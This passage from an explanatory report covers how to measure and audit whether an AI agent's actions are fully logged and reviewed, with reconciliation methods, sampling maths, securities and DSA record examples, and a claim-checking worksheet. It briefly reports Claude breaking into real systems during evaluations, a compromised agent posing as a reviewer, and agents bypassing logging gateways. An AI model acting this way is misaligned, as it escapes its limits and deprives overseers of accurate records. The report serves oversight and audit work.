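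A request that the gateway refuses never reaches the account system, so the firm has to check refusals by comparing the gateway's entries with the harness's log of the calls it sent. This check is weaker, since a faulty harness might lose the same calls, but it is better than relying on the gateway's own count of refusals.

### Matching the two accounts in both directions

Reconciliation of the constructed month gives four groups:

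| | Record in the audit trail | No record |
|---|---|---|
| **Freeze in the account system** | 9,940 | 60 |
| **No freeze in the account system** | 15 | Unknown |

As Zhao explains, the financial auditing standard ISA 315 makes the same distinction between *completeness*, meaning that every event has a record, and *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened. A firm tests completeness by looking for each account-system event in the trail, and occurrence by looking for each trail record in the account system. If it tests only completeness, it will find the 60 events with no record but miss the 15 records with no matching event.

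The constructed firm could run the reconciliation like this:

1. It fixes the period and the scope in writing before anyone sees the counts, and waits a day after the month ends for late entries.
2. Someone outside the team that runs the agent exports the freezes from the account system.
3. Software matches freezes to records by correlation identifier, then checks that the account and the scope agree. If the record shows a low-risk freeze and the account system shows a full one, the pair goes on the list of discrepancies.
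4. The software tries to match the leftovers by account and time, and labels any pairs it finds as probable.
5. A person looks for the cause of every remaining leftover on either side.

The timing of the 60 unrecorded freezes can help an engineer find the cause. The agent freezes an account about every four minutes, so if 45 of the 60 fell within the same three hours, the log was probably down. If they are spread evenly over the month, the engineer should look for a fault that affects one kind of freeze, or a way for freezes to bypass the gateway.

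The 15 unmatched records could have several causes:

- The gateway stored its intention and then crashed, so the freeze never happened. This is harmless if the record already has the outcome "not applied".
- The harness repeated a request, and the gateway wrote two records for one freeze.
- A software fault damaged the identifier. The record then belongs to one of the 60 freezes that seem to have none. If this were true of all 15, only 45 freezes would lack a record and coverage would be 99.55%.
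- The freeze took place seconds before midnight on the last day, and the two systems assigned it to different months.
- The export from the account system left out some accounts, for example business customers whose data the firm had just moved to another database.
- The freeze never happened, and the record is false. A faulty harness may have reported a success, or somebody may have invented records to improve the figures.

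An incomplete export distorts the measurement most, because the true number of freezes is then higher than 10,000 and the firm cannot see any freeze missing from both lists. If all 15 records describe real freezes and the two systems lose entries independently, the mark-recapture formula biologists use to estimate animal populations gives the expected number missing from both as 60 × 15 ÷ 9,940, or about 0.09. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because if an engineer changed the account database directly, the freeze might leave no entry in either system. Zhao therefore treats it as impossible to show, even after two-way reconciliation, that no action bypassed every recorded path.

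### Anthropic's search for runs with internet access

Anthropic's search for the evaluations in which Claude broke into real systems shows how hard it is to find every case without a reliable list of the runs to check. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out another set of runs that turned out to have internet access, so it missed the fourth incident.

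The wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts covered many non-security evaluations, training environments, the logs of agents working for other agents, and everything from the company's Frontier Red Team. In September 2026 the company reported finding no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The people who designed this search also knew beforehand what the four looked like.

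A second record, such as a network log, might have made the work much easier. In its July disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. A network log shows which machines connected to the internet, regardless of how people believed they were configured, so it could have identified which runs to read. Without that information, reviewers have to search almost everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes that almost no other developer could do that at this scale, and that it still took until August to find an incident from January.

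### The error limit in US securities trading

Securities regulators have set numerical limits for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which is much larger than any AI system's audit trail. CAT collects every order, cancellation, change and trade in US shares and exchange-listed options. Its volume in 2024 was 154 trillion events, according to a notice published by GovInfo, the US government's document service.

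The exchanges run the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) under an agreement called the CAT NMS Plan. Brokers must report an event by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and correct any errors by 8 a.m. on the third. The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary* (2024) defines a broker's error rate as its errors divided by its processed records, and sets the maximum at 5%. Errors include late records, rejected records that the broker has not corrected, and records that the system cannot link to other events in the same order. A record with several faults counts once, as in the joint rate.

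Actual error rates are far below the limit. The July figures in the table come from the August issue of CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026), the June figures from the previous issue, and the March figures from the April issue.

| Month in 2026 | Error rate, shares | Error rate, options |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
| June | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

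In July, the rate for shares was about 1/55 of the maximum allowed. A limit this loose can identify a broker in serious trouble, but it gives the others little reason to improve. The monthly report cards may give them more reason to, because they show each broker's rate beside the average for brokers of similar size.

The rate also has the weakness described above, since its denominator is the number of records that brokers submitted. Neither the numerator nor the denominator includes orders that brokers never reported or records in files that fail the first technical check.

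The system can detect some of these omissions by comparing different brokers' reports. If broker A reports sending an order to broker B, and B reports nothing, A's record stays unlinked and counts as an error for A. B's report card lists this as a "named error", but named errors do not count towards B's error rate, so B can omit records and keep a good score.

Regulators know that the error rate alone is not enough to measure completeness. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists unreported events first among its findings. It also mentions firms that never corrected wrong data because the system had not flagged it. The effective practices it describes include comparing a firm's submissions with its own order and trade records, and checking the reporting portal every day whatever the error rate.

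In November 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would submit substantially the same data, and that the SEC will accept comments until 25 January 2027. Under the proposal, firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, check them before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs of those checks for three years. The constructed firm needs a similar but less precise check, because it measures its five minutes from one system's clock to another's.

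### Setting the target

Nian and colleagues call a run of an agent auditable if it meets seven thresholds at once, which each organisation sets for itself. Four of them apply to measures that have already come up: action coverage, record fidelity, the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record, and the strength of protection against changes. The other three are:

- *lifecycle phase coverage*, the share of the run's phases, such as a retry or an approval, that an auditor can identify from the record;
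- *gap burden*, the amount of the run that falls in unrecorded phases, measured in steps or in time;
- *attribution completeness*, the share of actions for which the record shows the whole chain of responsibility.

The seven measures include gap burden because phases differ in length, so a run with 90% phase coverage might be missing one step or a thousand. A high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another. This rule is sensible because perfect signatures don't help if half the actions are missing. None of the measures covers review tickets, so a firm that uses tickets has to add its own threshold for them.

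Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their paper gives no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds. The hypothetical firm chose its 99.9% target for the joint rate, so it has to justify that target by how a failure would affect customers. OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents has coverage of slightly more than 99.9%, which suggests that such a level is achievable at high volume, but this figure measures something different from the joint rate.

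A 99.9% target allows the firm 10 failures among 10,000 freezes, but it had 210. The 70 freezes that never got a ticket matter most. If 3% of freezes are mistakes, about two of those 70 were mistakes that nobody was assigned to find. With 10 such freezes a month, this would happen to about one customer every three months. A manager can discuss whether that frequency is acceptable much more easily than whether 99.9% is.

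#### Whether to demand 100%

The argument for a target of 100% is that every missing record concerns a real customer, and an allowance can turn into permission to ignore the first ten missing records. But even an excellent system would usually miss that target. If each freeze has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the hypothetical firm would get through a month without a failure only 37% of the time. People soon stop reacting to an alarm that goes off in most months, or find reasons why a particular failure shouldn't count.

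A firm can avoid much of this by setting one target for the first attempt and a stricter one for the result after repairs. The conditions for retiring the reporting system that preceded CAT are a precedent. According to A-Team Insight, the error rate over 180 days had to average at most 5% before corrections and 2% after. The rate of linking related events had to be at least 95% before corrections and 98% after.

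The constructed firm could require 99.9% within five minutes and 100% by the end of the next working day. The ten failures this permits would not count as a breach, but the firm would still have to investigate each one. When repairing a record, an engineer can rebuild the account and the scope from the account system's entry, but not the agent's inputs if nobody kept them. Nian and colleagues add that signing a record later cannot prove that nobody changed it before the signature. The firm should therefore mark each repaired record as repaired and each field it could not recover as lost.

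The system also has to perform better than the target to meet it reliably. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the count would exceed 10 by chance in about four months out of ten. At half that rate, it would do so about once in 70 months. Both figures assume that failures are independent, but a single outage can easily cause 50 at once.

#### Separate targets by severity

An overall rate can hide a problem with the actions that matter most. Suppose 120 of the constructed firm's 210 failures affected its 2,000 high-risk freezes. The joint rate would then be 94.0% for high-risk freezes and 98.9% for low-risk ones, but the overall rate would still be 97.90%.

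The firm should apply the 99.9% target to each group separately, which allows two failures among the high-risk freezes and eight among the others. Percentage targets are not useful for rare actions. If the agent closes 30 accounts a month, with a person's approval, a 99.9% target would allow 0.03 failures a month, so the firm may as well aim for zero.

#### What a breach should trigger

The response to a breach needs to be settled in advance, because in the month itself there will always be a reason to wait. A monthly figure also arrives too late to help anyone whose account has been frozen for three weeks. The constructed firm could run the reconciliation every hour and agree on these responses:

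| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One freeze without a full record or a timely ticket | Open a ticket at once if there is none, and repair the record by the end of the next working day |
| Three failures in a day | Telephone the engineer on call |
| More than 10 failures in any 30 days | Report to a manager outside the team that runs the agent, who decides whether to restrict it |
| An unmatched record or freeze that nobody can explain within a week | Treat it as a possible security incident |

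If failures are independent and the system is running exactly at its target, three failures in a day would occur by chance about once in 200 days, so the engineer should rarely get a false alarm.

Thieves benefit if the agent stops freezing accounts, so the manager might limit it to low-risk freezes, which customers can lift themselves, until an engineer finds the fault. That seems better than switching it off, unless the missing records are a sign that someone else has taken control of it.

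### Planted actions and samples

Reconciliation depends on the second writer, so the firm needs to test that too, which it can do by planting actions of its own. If the constructed firm freezes 100 dummy accounts in a month, it knows the correct count without consulting either system. If the account system's export shows only 98 of them, the denominator is probably too small, which is a more serious problem than the 60 missing records.

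The planted freezes should cover every way a freeze can happen, including a repeated request from the harness and a direct login to the account system. They should also happen at different times of day, because a log may fail only during the nightly backup. If the software can recognise the dummy accounts and treats them differently, the test proves little about whether freezes of real accounts are logged.

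Some comparisons need a person. Software can check that a record contains a rule version, but someone may have to look at the evidence to see whether the inputs are right. For this the firm has to rely on a sample. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failure in n randomly chosen actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a target with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough that this chance is at most 5% when p is at the limit, which gives

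n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Target | Actions to check, with no failure found |
|---|---|
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.5% | 598 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

To support a claim of 99.9% completeness, a firm needs to check about 3,000 actions without finding a failure. If it finds one failure, it needs to check about 4,750 in total, and if it finds two, about 6,300. For a claim about one particular month of 10,000 freezes, roughly 2,400 checks with no failures are enough, because the sample is a large share of that month's freezes. A firm that checks 100 records and finds nothing wrong has shown only that its failure rate is probably below 3%.

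At six minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 300 hours, more than the hypothetical firm's three analysts spend on tickets in a month. The firm could instead check 250 a month and make the claim once a year, though the yearly average could hide a bad month. The time required is a strong reason to let software do as much of the matching as possible.

The sample must come from the account system's list of freezes, because a sample drawn from the audit trail can reveal empty fields but not missing records. The sample should also cover every kind of action. FINRA's findings on trading records include firms whose samples were unreasonably small, lacked a variety of orders and events, or did not represent all their trading desks in proportion.

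### Inconsistent entries in the Digital Services Act database

Online platforms must send the European Commission a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. The public database of these statements is one of the few large records of automated decisions that outsiders can examine. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630.27 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the totals in the platforms' transparency reports for the same months.

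The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. The two columns should agree.

| Platform | Database, millions | Platform's own report, millions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
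| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database. In other cases, the database lists more actions than the report. For actions that began with a notice of illegal content, Snapchat had about 1.76 million entries in the database and 2,961 in its report. Some of the differences may therefore come from how platforms classify actions rather than from lost entries.

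Outsiders cannot tell which, because the statements do not identify individual posts or users and the reports contain only totals. For Facebook, dividing the database's count by the report's gives 107%, which cannot be a coverage rate. Even if the two totals were equal, each side could be missing millions of entries. Both counts also come from the platform itself, so neither is an independent check on the other.

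Delays were another problem. Platforms must submit statements "without undue delay", but the rule sets no limit in days that would make violations easy to identify. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn and Snapchat submitted theirs practically the same day. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days.

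Many entries were uninformative even though every field had a value. Pinterest gave the content type of all its statements as "other". Facebook and Instagram did the same for more than 75% of theirs, although the accompanying labels show that those statements were about accounts. In practically all of its statements, X reported acting without automation on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible.

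These faults are not new. *The DSA Transparency Database (2023)* analysed 353.12 million records from the first 100 days and found that platforms only partly followed the database's philosophy and structure. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) also found significant discrepancies in 439 million statements. The Commission introduced common templates for the transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to fit them, but many of the earlier problems remained. A standard format makes the comparison easier, but someone still has to act on the result.

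### How people game the target

When a manager's bonus or a regulator's approval depends on a completeness target, people have a reason to raise the number without improving the records. These studies don't prove that any platform distorted its figures on purpose. The table applies five ways of inflating the number to the constructed month, in which the undistorted joint rate is 97.90%.

| Tactic | Reported joint rate | Countermeasure |
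|---|---|---|
| Reclassify the 60 unrecorded freezes as "maintenance", outside the scope | 98.49% | Fix the scope beforehand, and recalculate earlier months after any change |
| Add 90,000 perfectly recorded internal notes to the count | 99.79% | Set a separate target for each kind of action |
| Write "n/a" in the 100 empty fields | 98.90% | Check values against their source |
| Start the five minutes when the worker asks for the ticket | 98.30% | Start from the account system's time for the freeze |
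| Close tickets unread | 97.90% | Test the reviewers with planted tickets |

A team that combined the first, third and fourth tactics could report 9,930 complete freezes out of 9,940, which rounds to 99.90%, without repairing any records.

Narrowing the scope is the hardest tactic to spot because some exclusions are reasonable. For example, the constructed firm should leave out its own planted freezes. It helps to list every exclusion beside the result, with the number of actions removed and who approved it. The same applies to relabelling. If a script approves freezes in bulk under a manager's name, they may disappear from the count of automated actions even though nobody looked at them.

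Checking what fields contain takes more work than checking that they are filled in. Software can confirm that the rule version was in force at the time of the freeze and that the recorded scope matches the account system. It can also count how often each field contains "n/a", "other" or "unknown". An outcome of "unknown" may be accurate for the first minute or two after a crash, but it should count as missing if it hasn't been updated a day later.

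The joint rate cannot detect unread tickets, since it measures only whether a ticket was created on time. Requiring analysts to close each ticket by a deadline might make this worse, because the fastest way to comply is to close tickets without reading them. The firm should publish both the joint rate and the share of planted mistakes that its analysts catch, and not let a high score on one excuse a low score on the other.

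Someone other than the people who run the agent should define the figure's terms, calculate it, and publish the counts as well as the percentage. For example, the counts might be 10,000 freezes, 9,940 records, 9,840 full records, 9,790 freezes with both a full record and a timely ticket, and 15 unmatched records. A reader could then calculate the joint rate and ask about the unmatched records.

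## Checking another organisation's claim that everything is logged and reviewed

A buyer, outside auditor or regulator usually starts with a sentence in a sales document, such as "a person reviews every action our AI takes", and rarely has access to the firm's systems at that stage. Zhao sets out a procedure for turning such a sentence into a claim an outsider can check. The procedure borrows from professional assurance work, in which an accountant accepts a job only after asking whether suitable criteria exist and whether they will be able to get the evidence.

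### Rewriting the claim

Before looking at any records, the auditor and the operator agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Otherwise an operator who has already seen the exceptions might define the scope to leave them out.

In Zhao's invented case, a firm with a document agent states that "a person approves every external email". The firm has an *authorisation server*, a separate system that issues permissions, called *grants*. The rewritten claim looks like this:

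| Element | Invented email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Everything the agent emailed to outside addresses with a file attached, from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent); grant log (the authorisation server); delivery log (the mail gateway) |
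| Decision rule | The three verdicts described below |

The new claim is narrower than the old one. It excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for one recipient. A buyer who reads it can ask what stops the agent from pasting a confidential document into the body of an email, which the old claim seemed to rule out.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

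The records *contradict* the claim if they show that at least one real action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is a missing item, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The records *support* the claim if there is evidence that they captured every action in scope, and all of those actions complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

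*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) uses almost the same three verdicts to diagnose faults in teams of AI agents. It proves that removing records can make a settled verdict unknown but can never reverse it, as long as nobody treats a missing record as proof that something did not happen. Auditors can use this result to check a decision rule, which is faulty if a firm could turn "contradicted" into "supported" by losing a log.

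### The email case in five evidence states

Zhao applies the March claim to five sets of evidence, all invented.

| State | Evidence | Finding | What settles it or leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Settings only: the agent may email any address, with an approval step switched on | March claim undecidable | Settings show what the agent could do, not what it sent |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server shows a person's prior approval | This email complied | The March claim still needs a match for every other delivery |
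| C | Email tx-23: a click in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email broke P-7, which contradicts the March claim | The complete server log would contain a grant if there were one |
| D | Email tx-31: no grant reference or correlation identifier, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable | Only the lost log could show whether a grant existed |
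| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails; the gateway shows four from the agent's account | The fourth email is undecidable | Nobody can tell who sent it |

States C and D differ mainly in whether the server's log survived. If the firm had also lost the log for the hour before tx-23, the auditor could not tell whether that email had a grant.

In state E, the second writer reveals a discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have told whether the agent sent the fourth one.

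### A logged confirmation and an authorisation

The recorded click for tx-23 is weak evidence of approval. The agent's own interface wrote the entry, so a faulty agent could have written it without anyone clicking. The entry also contains only a user's name and a time, so it doesn't show what the user approved. Even if he did click, he may have meant to send a summary to the firm's lawyer, while the agent sent a different file to a press address.

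The grant for tx-19 is much stronger. The authorisation server recorded it, and the grant gives the recipient and the attachment's hash. The mail gateway computed the same hash from the file it delivered, so a swapped attachment would have caused a mismatch.

Kasselman and colleagues take a similar view in the July version of their agent-authorisation draft (IETF, 2026). They treat a confirmation in the agent's interface as insufficient unless it is bound to a grant from the authorisation server. One method they suggest is to send the request to an authenticator app on the person's phone, which keeps the person's credentials away from the agent. They acknowledge that approvals in the middle of a task may need more design work. They also leave each organisation to decide which actions need a grant, so the rule that tx-23 broke comes from P-7, not from the draft.

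Neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood. The verdict on tx-23 also does not show whether the user wanted to send the email. He may have wanted to send it but skipped the proper approval.

### Why a signed log cannot prove completeness

Suppose the agent's signed and hash-chained log for a day contains two emails, a and b, both with valid grants. At least two histories fit that log:

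| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a and b | a, b and c |
| Emails without a grant | None | c |
| Agent's signed log | a and b | a and b |
| Claim that every email had a grant | True | False |
| Mail gateway's log | a and b | a, b and c |

Zhao calls a decision rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A rule that uses only the agent's log receives the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

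Signatures verify in both histories, because nobody altered an entry after the agent wrote it. A checkpoint held by an outside party doesn't distinguish them either, since the latest hash is also the same. For example, in Dai and colleagues' experiment with false records, the harness's own hash chain verified every time.

*Sequence numbers*, which count the entries, can reveal omissions if something other than the agent assigns them. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording teams of agents, has separate witnesses number the entries on each channel, so that an omission leaves a gap in the numbering. An agent that numbers its own entries could leave out email c and give its number to the next email.

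The gateway's log does differ between the two histories. In history 2, it has an entry for c, which contradicts the claim when combined with a complete grant log that has no grant for c. One exception is enough to disprove the claim, because the claim covers every email. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any violation, including one nobody suspects.

### Occurrence and completeness

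Reconciliation uses the auditing standard ISA 315's terms *occurrence* (recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event has a record). An article for students by the accountancy body ACCA explains how financial auditors test each one. To test occurrence, they pick sales from the ledger and look for the matching orders and dispatch notes. To test completeness, they pick customer orders and check that each one reached the ledger.

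If a vendor offers a buyer 50 audit records to inspect, the buyer can test only occurrence, meaning whether the recorded actions happened. Even if all 50 records are perfect, the buyer can't tell from them whether any actions are missing from the trail.

An auditor can compare a company's books with the records its suppliers and customers keep. Zhao points out that an agent's log has no such outside records to check it against unless somebody sets them up.

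### Testing the assumptions

Zhao's proofs depend on a simplified model. It assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, that the audited party cannot alter the writer's records, and that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. To support a claim in practice, the auditor also needs to know that no action can bypass the independent writer.

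A log's accuracy is hardest to guarantee when something breaks. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a gateway that stores each decision before returning it, and returns no decision if storage fails. The test made 155,946 requests over 70 runs, most of which included a deliberate fault such as a database crash. Every decision the gateway returned had a record. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, and crashed it in five further runs. Seven decisions that the gateway had already returned were lost from the record, at least one in each run, yet every hash chain still passed verification. An auditor should therefore ask how the gateway's database confirms its writes.

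The tests ran on one laptop and assumed an honest operator. Other software does worse. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did.

Even when a gateway's log is accurate, an entry marked "allowed" does not prove that the action ran, so the auditor also needs the account system's record. In Shaw's fault tests, the gateway stored 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline.

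An independent log can also record the wrong actor. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a message relay that accepted whatever sender name each message contained, so a compromised agent could pose as the reviewer.

A gateway that agents can bypass is probably the most serious problem, because its log still looks complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges that its recorder does not capture actions that bypass the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier claim of 100% coverage after a new count showed that the gateway checked 43 of 59 paths. The auditor should ask for a similar list of every route and login the agent could use, and then try some of them.

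A better design prevents any action from taking effect until its log entry is stored. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls such a log complete "by construction". The auditor then has to examine the design instead of looking for missing entries, although a bug could still let an action go unlogged.

Whether a record is independent enough depends on whom the auditor distrusts. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway. This separation protects against a careless agent team, but senior managers could order every team to change its records. A regulator who suspects the whole firm needs evidence from outside it, such as the customers' own copies of messages.

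### The fraud firm's claim

Suppose the hypothetical payments firm tells a regulator that "a person reviews every high-risk freeze". The worksheet below applies the method to that claim for November 2026, the month of freeze F-1042. All entries and results are invented.

| Field | Constructed entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person reviews every high-risk freeze" |
| Policy and version | Review policy, version 2: for each freeze that stops all outgoing payments and that only staff can lift, a fraud analyst signed in under his or her own login enters a verdict on that freeze by the ticket's deadline |
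| Actions and period | High-risk freezes by the fraud agent, 1–30 November 2026 |
| Records and writers | Freezes and their scope (account system); tickets and verdicts (ticketing software); staff logins (login server). Teams that do not run the agent export all three |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a freeze has no timely verdict from an analyst and the records that would show one are complete; supported if the list of freezes is complete and each has such a verdict; otherwise undecidable |
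| Result | Contradicted by five freezes; two more are undecidable |
| Missing record | Ticketing log for 03:00–04:00 on 17 November |
| Out of reach | Whether the analysts read the evidence and understood it |

The account system lists 2,000 high-risk freezes, and software finds a timely verdict from an analyst for 1,993 of them. F-1042 is one of these, because the analyst entered a verdict on that particular freeze at 09:58, before the noon deadline. Of the other seven, four had late verdicts, and one had a verdict entered by a script using a manager's login, according to the login server. The last two have no ticket, but both happened during the hour for which the firm lost its ticketing log, so an analyst may have reviewed them.

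The firm could truthfully say that analysts reviewed at least 99.6% of high-risk freezes on time. That figure is more useful to a buyer than "every", which five cases disproved, but it falls short of the firm's 99.9% target.

Using software to match all 2,000 freezes is much safer than sampling. A random sample of 300 would have had only about a 56% chance of including at least one of the five violations.

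The distinction between a confirmation and an authorisation also applies to reviews. If an analyst clicks "all overnight freezes checked", the entry isn't tied to any account, scope or evidence. The verdict should identify the freeze and the version of the record the analyst saw. Software outside the fraud team's control should store it, because a team under pressure has a motive to invent reviews. Zhao's model allows for this by not taking the audited party's word for approvals, although it does assume that the party doesn't invent actions.

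A ticket can have every required field and still be worthless. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) distinguishes whether a decision record has the right format, whether its content is specific enough to use, and whether it is true. In a test on 164 damaged versions of three synthetic records, an ordinary format check rejected every version with a missing required field and accepted all the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were blank. Checking a record alone cannot establish whether it is true, so the regulator should also ask what share of planted mistakes the hypothetical firm's analysts catch.

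### The Auditability Card

A buyer has to know which records exist before it can write such a worksheet. Nian and colleagues propose an *Auditability Card*, six questions for the maker of an agent system to answer publicly. They fill in part of one for Aegis, their gateway program. The last column adds answers for the constructed fraud agent.

| Question | Aegis | Constructed fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
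| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and decision | Freezes, including failed and refused ones, with account and scope |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved; no delegation between agents | Request, rule check, retries, outcome and review |
| Which policies can software check? | Configurable rules about recorded fields | 17 of the firm's 20 rules |
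| What chain of responsibility is available? | The immediate executor and session; earlier delegation only in part | Agent version, rule version and the fraud team |
| What protects the records? | Signatures and a hash chain | The same, with an hourly checkpoint at an outside auditor |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery | Engineers can rebuild the account and scope, but not the agent's inputs |

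Nian and colleagues want papers that claim an agent is safe or ready for use to include a card. They also want software frameworks to fill in part of the card automatically from their settings. The card is only a disclosure by the seller, so a buyer still has to check the answers. It has no direct questions about who writes each record or whether an outsider can obtain it, which Zhao advises buyers to ask vendors. It also has no questions about who reviews the actions and how soon, so a buyer who cares about review should add them.

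The last question is easy to neglect. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but only about 22% to 24% once the researchers had removed all the agents' identifiers. The method only identifies which agent wrote existing text, so it would not help an auditor find a freeze that was never recorded.

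### Objections and the lack of a test

Zhao answers three objections. The first is that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough, which the two histories above refute. The second is that a person should approve every action individually. Zhao replies that this may encourage people to approve without thinking, whereas they can still check a grant that covers a defined batch of actions. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts gives some support to that concern, although a careless person can approve a bad batch too. The third is that logging under Article 12 of the EU AI Act is enough, but the article does not specify which records, from which writers, would settle a particular claim.

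The method also leaves out questions that professional auditors have to answer, such as how large a sample to take and how serious an exception must be to matter. This is a practical problem because one late review contradicts the claim just as a thousand missing reviews would. An auditor should report the number and seriousness of the exceptions along with the verdict.

Zhao acknowledges that nobody has tested the method on a real agent, and suggests testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields, entries or the whole independent log and re-signing what remains. Researchers would count the correct verdicts and false accusations, and measure how long each check takes. Nian and colleagues have not fully audited a deployed system either.

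Han's experiments on teams of AI agents are fairly close to this situation. A language model identified 26% of deliberately broken mechanisms from public outputs and 63% from internal records. This is a good reason for auditors to insist on seeing internal records. With a general prompt, the model's conclusions were often more certain than the records justified. Prompts that specified what counts as a violation and which records can prove one largely prevented this.

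The improvement did not carry over fully to other software. When Han removed irrelevant records, the model kept its verdict in all 287 valid benchmark comparisons, but in only 13 of 28 comparisons from a system that other developers had built. It still answered "unknown" whenever the decisive record was missing. An auditor who wants a language model to apply the worksheet should first test the model on cases from the audited firm for which the correct answers are already known.
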